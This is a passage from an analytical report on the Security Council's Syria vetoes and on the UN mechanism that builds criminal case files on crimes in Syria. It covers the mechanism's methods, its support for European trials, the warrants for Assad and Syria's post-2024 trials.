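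Attacks on civilians in Syria continued after the vote. A week after the double veto, a group of UN human rights experts warned that it was likely to expose the population to further violations (Scoop, *Syria*, 2014). The commission's next report to the UN Human Rights Council, covering January to July 2014, describes government forces still carrying out massacres and widespread attacks on civilians. These crimes were already happening before the vote, so they do not show that the veto emboldened anyone.

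### Later vetoes on Syria

The 2014 veto was the fourth on Syria, after one in October 2011 and two in 2012. By the end of 2025, Russia had vetoed 18 draft resolutions on Syria, and China had joined it on 10 of them. The drafts concerned ceasefires, sanctions, aid deliveries and chemical weapons.

In 2017 Russia used its veto to end the Joint Investigative Mechanism. The Council had unanimously created it in August 2015 to identify who was using chemical weapons, which the commission had been unable to do. The UN ran the mechanism with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons. The mechanism's investigators blamed government forces for several chlorine attacks and Islamic State for attacks with mustard gas. In 2017 they were examining an April sarin attack that had killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun.

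The mandate was due to expire in November. On 24 October Russia vetoed an extension, saying the Council should see the findings on Khan Shaykhun first. Two days later the investigators reported that the Syrian government was responsible for the attack there. Russia rejected their conclusion, objecting among other things that they had not visited the site. It vetoed two more attempts to extend the mandate, on 16 and 17 November. China abstained all three times.

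The Council had to keep renewing the body's mandate, so any permanent member could end it by vetoing a renewal. In June 2018 the members of the OPCW, where no state has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria.

### Attempts to restrain the veto

Abolishing or limiting the veto would require an amendment to the Charter, which all five permanent members would have to ratify. Reformers have therefore tried to persuade them to use it less. In 2013, France proposed that the five voluntarily suspend the veto in cases of mass atrocity. Its foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, suggested that the UN Secretary-General decide whether a situation qualified, at the request of at least 50 states. But Fabius excluded cases that touched a permanent member's vital national interests, and Russia, which had a naval base in Syria and an ally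 in Assad, could easily have claimed that exception in 2014.

Several states that voted for the Syria referral, including Rwanda, Luxembourg and Jordan, supported the French plan in their speeches that day. France and Mexico turned the plan into a political declaration in 2015, and more than 100 states have since backed it. In October 2015, a group of small and medium-sized states, with Liechtenstein playing a leading part, issued a separate code of conduct for both elected and permanent Council members. States that sign it promise not to vote against a credible draft resolution that aims to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Each state judges for itself which drafts are credible, and the code has no exception for vital interests.

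More than 120 states have signed the code, including France and Britain. Neither had vetoed anything since 1989, so they gave up little. China, Russia and the United States have signed neither text. According to UN coverage of one General Assembly debate, the American delegate said his country would refrain from using the veto except in rare, extraordinary circumstances. Between October 2023 and September 2025, the United States cast eight vetoes, all on Gaza or Palestinian membership of the UN.

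General Assembly resolution 76/262, which Liechtenstein also led, does not depend on the permanent members' agreement. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 April 2022, two months after Russia vetoed a resolution on its own invasion of Ukraine. Whenever a permanent member casts a veto, the Assembly must now debate the situation within ten working days, unless it is already dealing with the matter in an emergency special session. The resolution also invites the Security Council to send the Assembly a special report at least 72 hours before the debate.

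The rule first applied a month later, when Russia and China vetoed new sanctions on North Korea. By the end of August 2026 permanent members had used the veto on 20 occasions under the rule, as the table in United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024) shows. The Assembly held debates on 14 of these cases and took up the other six in emergency sessions. It has passed resolutions in some of the emergency sessions, but in none of the debates. In 2025 it asked its president to summarise each debate and add recommendations for action.

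Vetoes have become more frequent. Permanent members blocked 37 drafts between 2015 and 2024, compared with 30 in the previous 25 years, and the seven they blocked in 2024 were the most in any year since 1986. In November 2024 Russia alone vetoed a draft that called for an end to the fighting in Sudan and for the protection of civilians, the kind of text the code of conduct is meant to cover. These totals are an imperfect measure of restraint because they also rise when sponsors insist on a vote they know will fail.

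Supporters value the debates because a government that casts a veto now faces questions from the whole UN membership within about two weeks. Some delegates have complained that the meetings have little tangible effect, according to UN coverage of a 2025 debate. Global Issues' *General Assembly debates Security Council’s rising veto use* (2024) reports that Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, dismissed the resolution as self-promotion by the state that drafted it. There is no sign yet that the debates have changed how the permanent members vote.

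The rule also doesn't cover vetoes that a permanent member only threatens. From January 2013 to May 2014, the expectation of a Russian veto helped to keep the Syria referral off the Council's agenda, and under resolution 76/262 this would not have led to a debate. Security Council Report's suggestions for reform include documenting such "pocket vetoes". Until that happens, sponsors who want a permanent member to answer for blocking a draft have to force a vote they expect to lose, as France did.

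## The Syria mechanism: its creation and how it builds case files

On 21 December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted by 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to create the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM), a body that would gather evidence of crimes in Syria for future trials. It prepares cases for prosecutors but cannot charge, arrest or try anyone. The Assembly had never set up anything like it, and Russia and Syria argued that the Assembly had no right to do so.

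### How the draft passed

Liechtenstein led the drafting, with Qatar as its main partner. Liechtenstein's ambassador, Christian Wenaweser, introduced the text on behalf of 59 sponsors. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Christian Wenaweser* (2016), he reminded the Assembly that the commission of inquiry had produced "report after report" and that disagreement in the Security Council had made a referral to the ICC impossible. He proposed to start preparing criminal cases before knowing which court would hear them.

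The Assembly had acted before when the Council was deadlocked. United Nations University recounts that in December 2011, less than three months after Russia and China vetoed a Council draft on Syria, the Assembly adopted a resolution with many of the same provisions. The Assembly could only appeal to the parties in that resolution, but the body it created in 2016 could start work whether or not the parties complied.

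Russia and China voted against the 2016 draft too, as did Burundi and Nicaragua, but every state's vote has equal weight in the Assembly. With 105 votes in favour and 15 against, the draft would have easily met the two-thirds majority that the Charter requires on important questions, since abstentions do not count.

The draft also required much less of states than a referral would have. It gave no court jurisdiction over anyone, so the United States did not need the exemptions it had insisted on in the Darfur and Libya referrals. The United States joined the sponsors. The draft covered crimes by every party to the war. Voluntary contributions would fund the new body at first, and a UN official confirmed before the vote that it would add nothing to the current budget.

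Ten of the thirteen Security Council members that had voted to refer Syria to the ICC in 2014 voted for the mechanism. Nigeria abstained, and Chad and Rwanda do not appear in the roll call in the official record (UN General Assembly, 2016). India, Indonesia and South Africa also abstained, although South Africa's delegate had said that the draft "throws the entire United Nations system into crisis".

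Several of these governments complained about the procedure. Syria's ambassador, Bashar Ja'afari, said Liechtenstein had rushed the draft through in less than a week without consulting his country. When he introduced the draft, Wenaweser had said that the sponsors had held open consultations, but he conceded that they would have liked to talk to more delegations. Indonesia thought the mandate was unclear and might duplicate the commission's. Cuba objected that members were creating a body before anyone had written its terms of reference, and that they would have no vote on those terms. The complaint was fair, because the Assembly left the terms to the Secretary-General and they later became part of the legal dispute.

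### The dispute over the Assembly's powers

Ja'afari relied heavily on Article 12 of the Charter, which restricts the Assembly's recommendations on a situation while the Security Council "is exercising" its functions in relation to it. The Council had adopted a resolution on the evacuation of Aleppo two days earlier, so in his view the Assembly could not act.

The Assembly's president, Peter Thomson of Fiji, ruled against Ja'afari. Thomson explained that the Assembly had consistently taken "is exercising" to mean exercising at that moment, and that it had often made recommendations on matters the Council was also considering. The ICJ had accepted this practice in its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall Israel was building in the West Bank. Thomson offered Ja'afari the chance to put the ruling to a vote. He declined, but accused the UN's lawyers of having "cheated".

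Thomson's reading would leave Article 12 with little effect, since the Council had acted on Syria only two days before. His ruling is easier to defend on another ground he mentioned, that the two bodies were dealing with different items. The Council was trying to get people out of Aleppo, while the Assembly was arranging for someone to preserve evidence. Article 12 also restricts only recommendations, and the core of the resolution was a decision about the UN's own organisation.

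Russia's central objection was that the Assembly had created a kind of prosecutor. In a formal diplomatic letter, *Note verbale dated 8 February 2017* (2017), the Permanent Mission of the Russian Federation to the UN argued that analysing evidence and preparing files are prosecutorial tasks, and that the Charter gives the Assembly no such functions. The Assembly "cannot create an organ that has more powers than the Assembly itself", it wrote. Russia added that only the Security Council had ever created bodies to assist criminal investigations, and that the Assembly had at most asked the Secretary-General to negotiate with a consenting state, as it did over Cambodia's mixed court for Khmer Rouge crimes.

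*Russia Maintains Objection to General Assembly's Mechanism for Syria*, an article in the American online law journal Just Security, replies that Russia misdescribed the body. Article 10 of the UN Charter allows the Assembly to discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations on it. It could, for example, recommend that the Council refer Syria to the ICC or create a special tribunal. Before deciding, it may want to know whether there are viable cases against individuals, and Article 22 lets it set up any subsidiary bodies it considers necessary for its work.

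Article 11 supports this argument because it specifically allows the Assembly to discuss peace and security. It also requires the Assembly to refer any question needing "action" to the Council, but the ICJ held in 1962 that "action" here means coercive action, such as sanctions or the use of force. Collecting documents is not coercive action, so this requirement does not apply to it.

The Assembly does not use the files, which weakens the argument from Article 22. They are confidential and go to prosecutors, and the Assembly sees only general reports on the mechanism's work and funding. A 1954 advisory opinion provides a better answer to Russia. In it, the ICJ accepted that the Assembly, though not a court, could create a tribunal for UN staff with the power to give binding judgments. Russia's general rule is therefore too broad. The precedent is not exact, because the Assembly has undoubted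 authority over the UN's own employees, but the IIIM also needs far less authority than a tribunal. The Assembly gave the IIIM's staff little more power than any human rights group has to interview Syrian refugees in Berlin and record what they say.

Wenaweser defended the resolution in *Justice for Syria*, an article he wrote with James Cockayne, a researcher at United Nations University. They acknowledge that the Assembly's move was new in some respects but argue that in others it built on established precedents.

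Russia, Syria and Iran also argued that the mechanism needed Syria's consent, because Article 2(7) of the Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. Just Security answered that the IIIM exercises no authority over Syria or any Syrian and cannot enter the country without permission. Russia also claimed that the Assembly can create commissions of inquiry only with the agreement of the state concerned. That is hard to reconcile with the commission on Syria, which the Human Rights Council, a subsidiary body of the Assembly, created in 2011 without Assad's consent.

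The Secretary-General issued the terms of reference in January 2017 in report A/71/755, and they gave both governments new grounds for objection. They allow the IIIM to connect crimes with the persons responsible and to withhold evidence from states whose courts fall short of human rights standards. The Permanent Mission of the Syrian Arab Republic to the UN's *Letter dated 20 February 2017* (2017) calls such additions the most serious breach, because the Assembly's resolution had not mentioned them. But the Assembly had asked for files that would "facilitate and expedite" criminal proceedings, and files that did not identify those responsible would be of little use for that purpose.

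Nobody asked the ICJ for an advisory opinion, so no court has settled the dispute. Both governments refused to cooperate with the IIIM and urged other states to do the same. They also claimed that nothing it collected could be used as evidence in any criminal proceedings. But each court decides that under its own rules of evidence, and prosecutors in several countries have since asked for the mechanism's material.

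Russia was right that the Assembly could not give the IIIM certain powers. The Security Council acted under Chapter VII when it created the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s, so their prosecutors could indict suspects and their judges could issue orders that bound every state. The IIIM cannot summon a witness, search an office or order an arrest. In the resolution, published as the UN General Assembly's *International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism to Assist in the Investigation and Prosecution* (2017), the Assembly "calls upon" states and the warring parties to cooperate, but they are free to refuse. The Assembly had more authority over the rest of the UN, which it asked to give the IIIM access to all information and documentation.

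The lack of compulsory powers mattered most inside Syria. The IIIM's head told the UN General Assembly in 2025 that the mechanism needs the authorities' permission to operate there. Assad's government never gave that permission. The IIIM's *General Assembly Briefing on Syria* reports that the new authorities have since authorised investigative work on Syrian territory, including access to a detention facility.

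### A mandate between a commission and a prosecutor

The commission of inquiry continued its work alongside the IIIM, which had a "quasi-prosecutorial" mandate. Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, explained how their roles differed in a February 2017 speech, which the archive Syrian Memory reproduces as *International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism on international crimes*. The commission would keep collecting information directly, reporting publicly on broad patterns of violations and making recommendations to governments. The IIIM would mainly use information others had collected, turn it into files for courts, and publish little about what the files contained.

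A commission can stop once it has established that government forces tortured people in a prison, but the IIIM must also look for linkage evidence, which ties a particular person to crimes that others may have carried out. It must consider what that person knew and intended, and the legal basis on which a court could hold them responsible, such as ordering the torture, helping with it, or failing to stop subordinates.

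The terms of reference require the head of the mechanism to have extensive experience of criminal investigations and prosecutions, according to a fact sheet by the International Peace Institute (2017). The Secretary-General chose Catherine Marchi-Uhel, a French judge. Neither she nor her staff could take instructions from any government. The UN planned for around fifty staff, a small number for a war that had already killed hundreds of thousands of people, so the mechanism had to rely heavily on evidence from others.

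Wenaweser told the Assembly that the mechanism would apply the standards of proof used in criminal proceedings. But the IIIM does not claim that its large report on detention under Assad meets any particular standard, because the courts that may use the report apply different ones. The report's methodological annex, *The Mechanism's Mandate and Methodologies Related to the Preparation of Analytical Products* (2024), explains how the staff tested each type of evidence, so that a prosecutor can judge whether the material is strong enough for the court in question.

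### How the mechanism builds a case

The IIIM began by collecting existing evidence. Its early sources included the commission, the OPCW, the Joint Investigative Mechanism on chemical weapons, governments, human rights groups and individuals. Groups such as the Commission for International Justice and Accountability, a private organisation that collects evidence for war crimes trials, supplied large batches of documents from Syrian government offices. The IIIM collects further evidence when its analysis shows a gap or when a prosecutor asks for help.

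All this material goes into a central repository, where the staff maintain a chain of custody, a record of who has held each item and what they have done with it. A court can use this record to check that nobody has altered the item. The IIIM can guarantee the chain only from the day it receives the item. If an activist took a folder from an abandoned intelligence office in 2013 and kept it at home for two years without recording how he handled it, the staff can ask him how he found and stored it, but they will have no custody record for that period.

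The staff also test the authenticity of government papers by comparing them in bulk. They check whether the stamps, authors and addressees are consistent, and whether the papers fit witnesses' accounts of the issuing agency's hierarchy. They also look for cross-references between records that different people seized in different places. If a letter from Aleppo cites an order by number, and another group seized that order from a different office, a forger would have had to plant both documents.

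The IIIM generally avoids interviewing survivors whom another organisation has already interviewed, because repeated questioning can retraumatise them. When its own investigators interview a witness, they record the interview, verify the witness's identity and obtain informed consent. Where appropriate, they also warn the witness against self-incrimination. They treat former officials with particular care, since a former prison employee, for example, may blame others to protect himself.

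Most interview records the IIIM receives have identifying details blacked out, in line with the witness's consent. The IIIM concluded that such records could not, on their own, prove a fact that a conviction depends on. They can still support other evidence and help to show a pattern.

The IIIM establishes these patterns through what it calls its structural investigation, which examines types of crime and the organisations behind them rather than starting with a suspect or an incident, as a normal criminal investigation does. The results can support many separate cases. The IIIM opened a line of inquiry on government detention in 2019, starting with ten facilities, most run by intelligence agencies. It later added military hospitals and the military police, which allowed it to follow detainees through the system and identify the officials who controlled each stage.

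For the detention report, analysts studied in detail the accounts of 332 former detainees, 207 men and 125 women, including 15 who were aged 15 to 17 when arrested. They used another 169 records to confirm where the prisons were and when they operated. The sample is good evidence that the same abuses occurred in many places, but it can't be used to estimate what share of all Syrian detainees suffered them, because the analysts chose people who had been in at least one of the ten facilities and deliberately included a high proportion of the women's records.

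Case files are narrower than the structural investigation and may focus on one suspect, unit or incident. The IIIM chooses them by considering the strength of the evidence, the needs of prosecutors with active cases, and its duty to cover crimes by all sides.

The terms of reference require the files to include exculpatory evidence (evidence that favours the suspect), because a prosecutor who receives only incriminating evidence may charge the wrong person. Outsiders can't easily check whether the files meet this requirement. When the analysts assembled the detention sample, they excluded records with contradictions they could not resolve. That is reasonable in a study of patterns, but a defence lawyer might be most interested in those records. National courts cannot order the IIIM to produce them, because UN archives are immune from search and seizure, so the defence depends on a prosecutor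 who asks for everything and on staff who look for it.

### From a commission's paragraph to a charge

Suppose a commission reports, based on interviews with twelve survivors, that interrogators at Branch 900, an invented Military Intelligence prison in Damascus, beat detainees and gave them electric shocks throughout 2013, and that several died. Even if the report is entirely correct, a German prosecutor who learns that the former commander of Branch 900 now lives in Bremen cannot charge him based on that report.

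The prosecutor does not know who the twelve witnesses are, so the commission would have to ask them whether they would speak to a criminal investigator. Perhaps four agree, and the IIIM finds two more survivors of Branch 900 in another organisation's recorded interviews. These six can give evidence that a defence lawyer can challenge, while the commission's other eight accounts can only support theirs.

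The prosecutor must also show that the torture took place at Branch 900. Guards blindfolded prisoners and moved them between branches, so a survivor may be mistaken about where he was. Analysts can compare his account of the stairs, cells and transfer dates with what other detainees said and with official transfer orders.

A doctor can then examine the survivors under the Istanbul Protocol, the UN's guide to documenting torture, and say whether their scars fit their accounts. For the deaths, the analysts would turn to the Caesar photographs. Many of them show a card with the number of the security branch that had held the dead person. A forensic expert has already examined the condition of 6,821 people in these images, and the IIIM gave weight to his expertise and methods in its detention report.

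To charge crimes against humanity, the prosecutor needs proof of a wider attack on civilians. The IIIM's detention report can supply much of it, so German police do not have to investigate all the other prisons in Damascus.

The evidence so far does not concern the commander, and the commission's paragraph may not mention him. The IIIM searches the government papers and finds an order appointing him head of Branch 900 from February to November 2013, so he is not responsible as its commander for what happened there in January or December. It also finds monthly lists of deaths in custody addressed to him, with his initials on several, which suggests that he knew about the deaths. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if he had effective control of his subordinates, knew or should have known of their crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable steps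 to prevent or punish them. The prosecutor has to match the evidence to German law, which has its own rules on commanders.

A former guard tells the IIIM that the commander sometimes watched the beatings. He may be trying to excuse himself, so the analysts use his account only to support the documents and the survivors' testimony. They also find two papers that help the commander and belong in the file: a circular that forbids beatings, and a hospital record showing that he was having an operation in June, when three of the detainees died. The prosecutor might drop the three deaths from the case, and would have to find out whether anyone at Branch 900 had ever enforced the circular.

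The file now contains what the prosecutor needs to consider a charge. German authorities still have to question the witnesses themselves, arrest the commander and persuade a court. They may also decide the case is too weak, since the IIIM's conclusions do not bind them.

### Who can have the evidence

The IIIM can send material to a court or prosecutor on request or on its own initiative. The recipient must have jurisdiction over the crimes, be competent to prosecute them, and respect international human rights law, including the right to a fair trial. According to the IIIM's *Mandate*, the mechanism may share evidence only where the death penalty would not apply to the offences.

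The mechanism also will not support a trial in the defendant's absence if the court's only basis for hearing the case is universal jurisdiction, as the International Peace Institute notes. After the 2016 vote, Brazil had asked for a stricter rule, under which the mechanism would refuse evidence to any state that claimed universal jurisdiction without having the suspect on its territory. Under the current rule, prosecutors in such a state can use the evidence to investigate a suspect and seek his arrest, but the trial must wait until he is present.

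Syria complained in 2017 that the IIIM would choose between national courts without clear standards. The terms of reference did leave much of the detail to the mechanism's own procedures. But a UN body had to choose, because sending evidence to every court that asked might contribute to an unfair trial or an execution.

The death penalty rule now causes the most difficulty in Syria itself. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre reports that on 11 August 2026 a Syrian criminal court sentenced to death a defendant named Najib, who was present, and Bashar al-Assad, his brother Maher and six others, who were absent. The death penalty rule would have excluded these cases, although the mechanism's limit on trials in absentia would not, because Syria was prosecuting crimes on its own territory and did not need universal jurisdiction. As long as Syrian law allows execution for these crimes,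 the IIIM cannot give its files to Syria, where most of the victims and witnesses are, unless Damascus can guarantee that the penalty will not apply.

### From donations to the regular budget

States on both sides of the 2016 vote disliked the mechanism's dependence on voluntary contributions. Ja'afari said donors would decide its conclusions in advance, and singled out Qatar and Saudi Arabia, which supported armed groups fighting his government. Cuba and Ecuador also thought donations would undermine its impartiality. Argentina and Guatemala, which voted in favour, would have preferred money from the UN's regular budget, as would the resolution's sponsors. The Assembly promised in the resolution to revisit the funding question as soon as possible.

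Donations were also slow. By late February 2017 the UN had received 1.2 million dollars from the Netherlands and Liechtenstein and oral pledges of another million from Qatar, Belgium, Luxembourg and Hungary. It needed between 4 and 6 million to start work and expected to need about 13 million a year after that. Zeid told governments that the UN could not appoint the mechanism's leaders or plan its growth until it knew how much they would give. By the end of September, 31 countries and the European Union had promised just over 11 million dollars.

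On 27 December 2019 the Assembly included the IIIM in the regular budget, as the IIIM's *Founding Documents* record. All UN members must contribute to that budget, including those that voted against the mechanism. This answered the strongest criticism of the IIIM's independence and made its income more predictable. The Assembly had also set no end date for the IIIM, so Russia has not been able to end it by vetoing a renewal, as it did with the Joint Investigative Mechanism in 2017. Opponents can still try to cut the IIIM's funding, but they need the support of other Assembly members.

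The mechanism's share of the regular budget has not grown since 2020, although prosecutors' requests have increased and it can now work inside Syria. In its report to the Assembly, the IIIM (2026) warns that voluntary contributions are too small to cover the extra work.

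## The Syria mechanism's results in foreign courts and in Syria

By 31 January 2026, investigators, prosecutors and judges in 17 jurisdictions had asked the IIIM for help 544 times. No international court has tried anyone for crimes in the Syrian war, so the mechanism's evidence has gone mainly to national courts in Europe.

### Requests, cases and judgments

The IIIM received 13 requests in 2018, its first year of operation, according to its *Bulletin N° 12* (2024). The total had reached 344 by January 2024 (IIIM, 2024) and 437 a year later (IIIM, 2025). Another 107 arrived in the following twelve months, according to the *Report of the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism* (IIIM, 2026). After Assad fell, prosecutors also began asking for new kinds of help, such as tracing suspects who had fled Syria.

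The 544 requests concern 362 separate investigations and prosecutions, and the mechanism has assisted 259 of them. Its repository held 280 terabytes of material in mid-2025, according to the IIIM's *Bulletin #13*. Staff processed 96 batches of evidence in 2025, but a batch can range from the record of one interview to a full hard drive.

These totals are a poor measure of how much the help mattered. Assistance can mean a search of the repository or months of work finding witnesses and preparing them to testify. The totals do not separate investigations that led to charges from those that prosecutors dropped, or show how many cases would have failed without the IIIM. The size of the repository is even less informative, since an hour of video takes up far more space than a signed order that could convict a commander.

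The cases that governments have allowed the IIIM to disclose are a better guide. The IIIM's *Bulletin N° 14* (2025) lists 23 criminal judgments from six European countries, including at least one acquittal. In June 2024 the Stockholm District Court acquitted Mohammed H., a former Syrian general, because prosecutors had not proved that his division took part in the unlawful attacks they described. They lacked linkage evidence, which the IIIM was set up to find.

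Islamic State members are the suspects in seven of the 13 criminal cases described in *Bulletin #13*. Five others concern Assad's government or its allies, and one concerns a rebel group. The commission of inquiry had not found that Islamic State committed most of the crimes, but foreign courts mostly try people within their reach, such as Europeans who went to join Islamic State and refugees whom other refugees recognise. Assad's generals mostly stayed in Syria while he was in power.

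### What the mechanism added in Frankfurt, Düsseldorf and Paris

Alaa M., a Syrian military doctor, moved to Germany in 2015 and worked in hospitals there. The case against him began when Syrian witnesses and journalists identified him, and police arrested him in June 2020. The IIIM strengthened the case by supplying information and evidence and helping a key witness to testify. In June 2025 the Frankfurt Higher Regional Court sentenced him to life imprisonment for torturing, sexually abusing and killing detainees at a military hospital in Homs and a military intelligence prison in 2011 and 2012.

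The mechanism claims a larger role in the Düsseldorf case against Mohammad A. and Asmael K., two alleged Islamic State members who operated in southern Damascus. It says its evidence led to the war crimes charges against them. The court convicted both in September 2025. A conviction only for belonging to a terrorist group would not have covered what they did to particular victims.

Prosecutors who bring war crimes charges must also prove that an armed conflict existed at the time. One of the IIIM's first documents was a legal brief on when the fighting between Assad's government and the opposition became an armed conflict. The brief saved prosecutors from each having to research the early months of the war again. Courts have referred to it in several trials, including that of Majdi Nema, a former spokesman for the rebel group Jaysh al-Islam. A Paris court sentenced him to ten years in prison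 in May 2025 for complicity in recruiting child soldiers.

Most descriptions of this help come from the IIIM itself, which has an interest in showing donors its value. Its role in the French Dabbagh case was more visible because its former head, Catherine Marchi-Uhel, testified in court. Air force intelligence officers arrested Mazzen Dabbagh and his son Patrick in Damascus in November 2013, and both died after being detained. In May 2024 the Paris Assize Court sentenced three senior security officials, Ali Mamlouk, Jamil Hassan and Abdel Salam Mahmoud, in absentia to life in prison. Both victims were French citizens, so France did not need universal jurisdiction and the mechanism's restriction on trials in absentia did not apply.

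Mazzen's brother and human rights groups had taken the case to French investigators by 2016, and judges issued warrants for the three men in 2018, when the IIIM was just starting to take requests. The family, the groups and the investigators had therefore already connected the suspects to the two victims. Marchi-Uhel testified about the wider context, and the IIIM reports that the court also relied on its evidence and analysis. Such material helps to prove a wider attack on civilians, which one family's story cannot establish.

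The same research can support other cases. In November 2024 American prosecutors obtained an indictment of Hassan and Mahmoud for conspiring to abuse detainees, including US citizens, at the Mezzeh military airport, where the Dabbaghs had been held. The IIIM also supplied evidence and analysis for that investigation. But neither France nor the United States has the men in custody.

### The French warrants for Assad

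In November 2023, French investigating judges issued an arrest warrant for Assad over the August 2013 sarin attacks on Douma and Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus. Syrian and international human rights groups had filed a complaint in 2021, supported by survivors' testimony and other documentation. France's anti-terrorism prosecutors argued that the warrant was invalid because Assad was still president.

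Personal immunity protects a serving head of state from other countries' criminal courts, whatever the charge, and ends when he leaves office. Functional immunity lasts longer but covers only official acts. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the warrant in June 2024, reasoning that gassing one's own population cannot be part of a president's normal duties. That is an argument against functional immunity, since personal immunity applies whether or not an act was official.

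On 25 July 2025 the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, annulled the warrant for Assad. It held that personal immunity has no exception for crimes against humanity. But Assad had lost that immunity when he fell from power, so the investigating judges could issue a new warrant, which they did four days later. Also on 25 July, in a case involving a former governor of Syria's central bank, the court held that functional immunity does not bar prosecution for such crimes.

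French judges had already issued another warrant for Assad on 20 January 2025, six weeks after his fall. It concerns a June 2017 attack on Daraa that killed Salah Abou Nabout, a French-Syrian citizen. Assad was the fifth person to face a warrant in the case. The IIIM contributed information, evidence and legal analysis to it. The IIIM also assisted the investigation that led to a September 2025 warrant over the 2012 shelling of Homs, which killed the French photographer Rémi Ochlik and wounded the reporter Edith Bouvier.

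The immunity ruling makes the 2014 veto look more consequential. The ICC can issue warrants for serving presidents, as it did for al-Bashir, but French courts cannot. Russia and China had blocked the ICC referral, and French courts could not issue a valid warrant for Assad until he left office. He now lives in Russia, which has shown no sign of surrendering him.

### Access to Syria after December 2024

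Robert Petit, Marchi-Uhel's successor as head of the IIIM, led its first visit to Damascus in December 2024, less than two weeks after Assad fled. He found the new authorities "very receptive", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Investigative Team Says Syria’s New Authorities ‘Very Receptive’ to Probe*. The original Caesar files were in a protected building, but many of the documents lay in piles in its corridors.

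Assad's government had called the mechanism illegal. When Petit addressed the General Assembly in April 2025, Syria's new foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, attended and called the mechanism's work "a key component of accountability in Syria". The ICTJ's *IIIM Head Concludes His Visit to Damascus* (2025) records that Petit had met al-Shaibani in Damascus earlier that month.

Permission to work in Syria came more slowly. The IIIM asked to open a field office in May 2025 and later asked to send a liaison officer in the meantime, but both requests were still pending at the end of January 2026. Its staff visited Syria almost every month but needed separate approval for each mission. Two foreign governments had meanwhile asked it to collect evidence inside Syria on the detention system and on chemical weapons.

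According to the state news agency SANA, Petit told the Assembly in April 2026 that in February the authorities had allowed the mechanism to investigate inside Syria for the first time. His staff gained access to a detention facility and collected evidence for a foreign prosecution, and Syrian courts might also use that evidence. The IIIM's *First Evidence Collection Conducted in Syria* identifies the site of the first collection as Al-Khatib, the Damascus prison that Branch 251 of the General Intelligence Directorate used to run.

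In January 2022, before anyone could inspect Al-Khatib prison, a German court in Koblenz sentenced its former head of investigations, Anwar R., to life imprisonment for crimes against humanity. Survivors living in Europe described the building and what happened inside. The IIIM lists the case among those it supported and has given the Syrian government Arabic and English translations of the judgment. Investigators now have access to the prison and can check other survivors' descriptions against the cells and corridors.

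The mechanism's main Syrian partner is the National Commission for Transitional Justice, which the new president created by decree in 2025. In April 2026 the government agreed to let the IIIM send an evidence officer to Damascus to help the commission manage information. In May the IIIM held its first workshop in Syria, on handling large collections of digital evidence, and in June it trained officials to plan investigations and interview witnesses. A plan for joint work and a lasting presence in Syria was still under discussion in September, according to the IIIM's *Strengthening cooperation across borders is critical to advancing accountability* (2026).

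The IIIM has paused a case file on chemical and conventional attacks in 2017 because it needs Syrian government archives, witnesses inside the country and more material from the OPCW. In *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*, Abdulghany (2026) warns Syrian prosecutors not to charge any detainee with using chemical weapons unless they can identify a particular incident and evidence for it.

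### Syria's own trials

In early 2026 the IIIM knew of several Syrian investigations into Assad's government but no scheduled trials. A Damascus court issued the first verdict against Assad in August, sentencing him to death. His co-defendant Atef Najib had been a security chief in Daraa in 2011, when the detention and torture of boys accused of writing anti-government graffiti helped set off the uprising. The convictions were for murder, torture and arbitrary detention, according to Gulf Times' *Damascus Criminal Court sentences Bashar Al Assad, Atef Najib* (2026).

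The same court then opened a trial of 26 people on 16 November, 24 of them absent, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. Assad is a defendant again, along with Mamlouk, whom the Paris court had convicted in 2024. Later in November the court sentenced another man, Adnan al-Aboud, to death for complicity in fatal torture as a crime against humanity.

That charge may lack a basis in Syrian law. The IIIM had noted in February that Syria's penal code did not expressly cover the full range of international crimes and that a transitional justice law was still in draft. A court can try to rely on international law, which already prohibited torture and crimes against humanity when the defendant acted, but it still needs a basis in Syrian law for the charge and the sentence.

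The government is also pursuing suspects in older massacres. In October security forces arrested Ali Kayali, a militia leader they suspect of playing a central role in the 2013 killings in al-Bayda and Baniyas. The Syrian Network for Human Rights counted 459 civilian deaths there, according to The National's *Syria sentences two to death over coastal sectarian violence* (2026). In September 2013 the UN commission blamed government forces and allied militias for the killings. Syria made this arrest 13 years later, after a change of government.

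Accountability is harder for the new authorities when the suspects are their own forces. On 6 March 2025, Assad loyalists attacked army and security positions on the coast and killed 238 personnel. Pro-government fighters then killed hundreds of civilians from the Alawite minority, to which the Assad family belongs. A national investigative committee documented 1,426 civilian deaths but found no organised campaign, attributing the abuses to individuals and small groups.

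Shafaq News' *Syria court hands death sentence over coastal violence* reports that Reuters journalists found chains of command leading towards senior authorities in Damascus. The UN commission concluded that both sides had probably committed war crimes. A military court in Aleppo put seven loyalists and seven members of the government's forces, all men, on public trial.

The court announced its verdicts in September and October 2026. Judging by the numbers, all four defendants in the September verdicts were loyalists. If so, three of the seven loyalists received death sentences, one received life, one 20 years and one 12 years, and one was acquitted. On the government side, one soldier received 20 years for murder, four others received between two months and three years, and two were acquitted, according to Shafaq News' *Syria sentences two to death over coastal violence* (2026).

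The difference in sentences does not by itself prove bias, since the charges differed and the evidence may have too. The choice of defendants is more troubling, because seven men from the government's forces is very few for killings on this scale, and the highest rank mentioned among those convicted was captain. Still, the trials were public and a government soldier was convicted of murder, which is more than Assad's courts offered his victims.

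Petit told the Assembly in April that victims and civil society groups did not want a process that recognised only some people's suffering. His mandate covers all sides, so it can include the coastal killings. But he needs the government's permission to work in Syria, and he could lose that access if he investigates its commanders. ICC investigators have a similar problem in Sudan.

### Executions and the ICC

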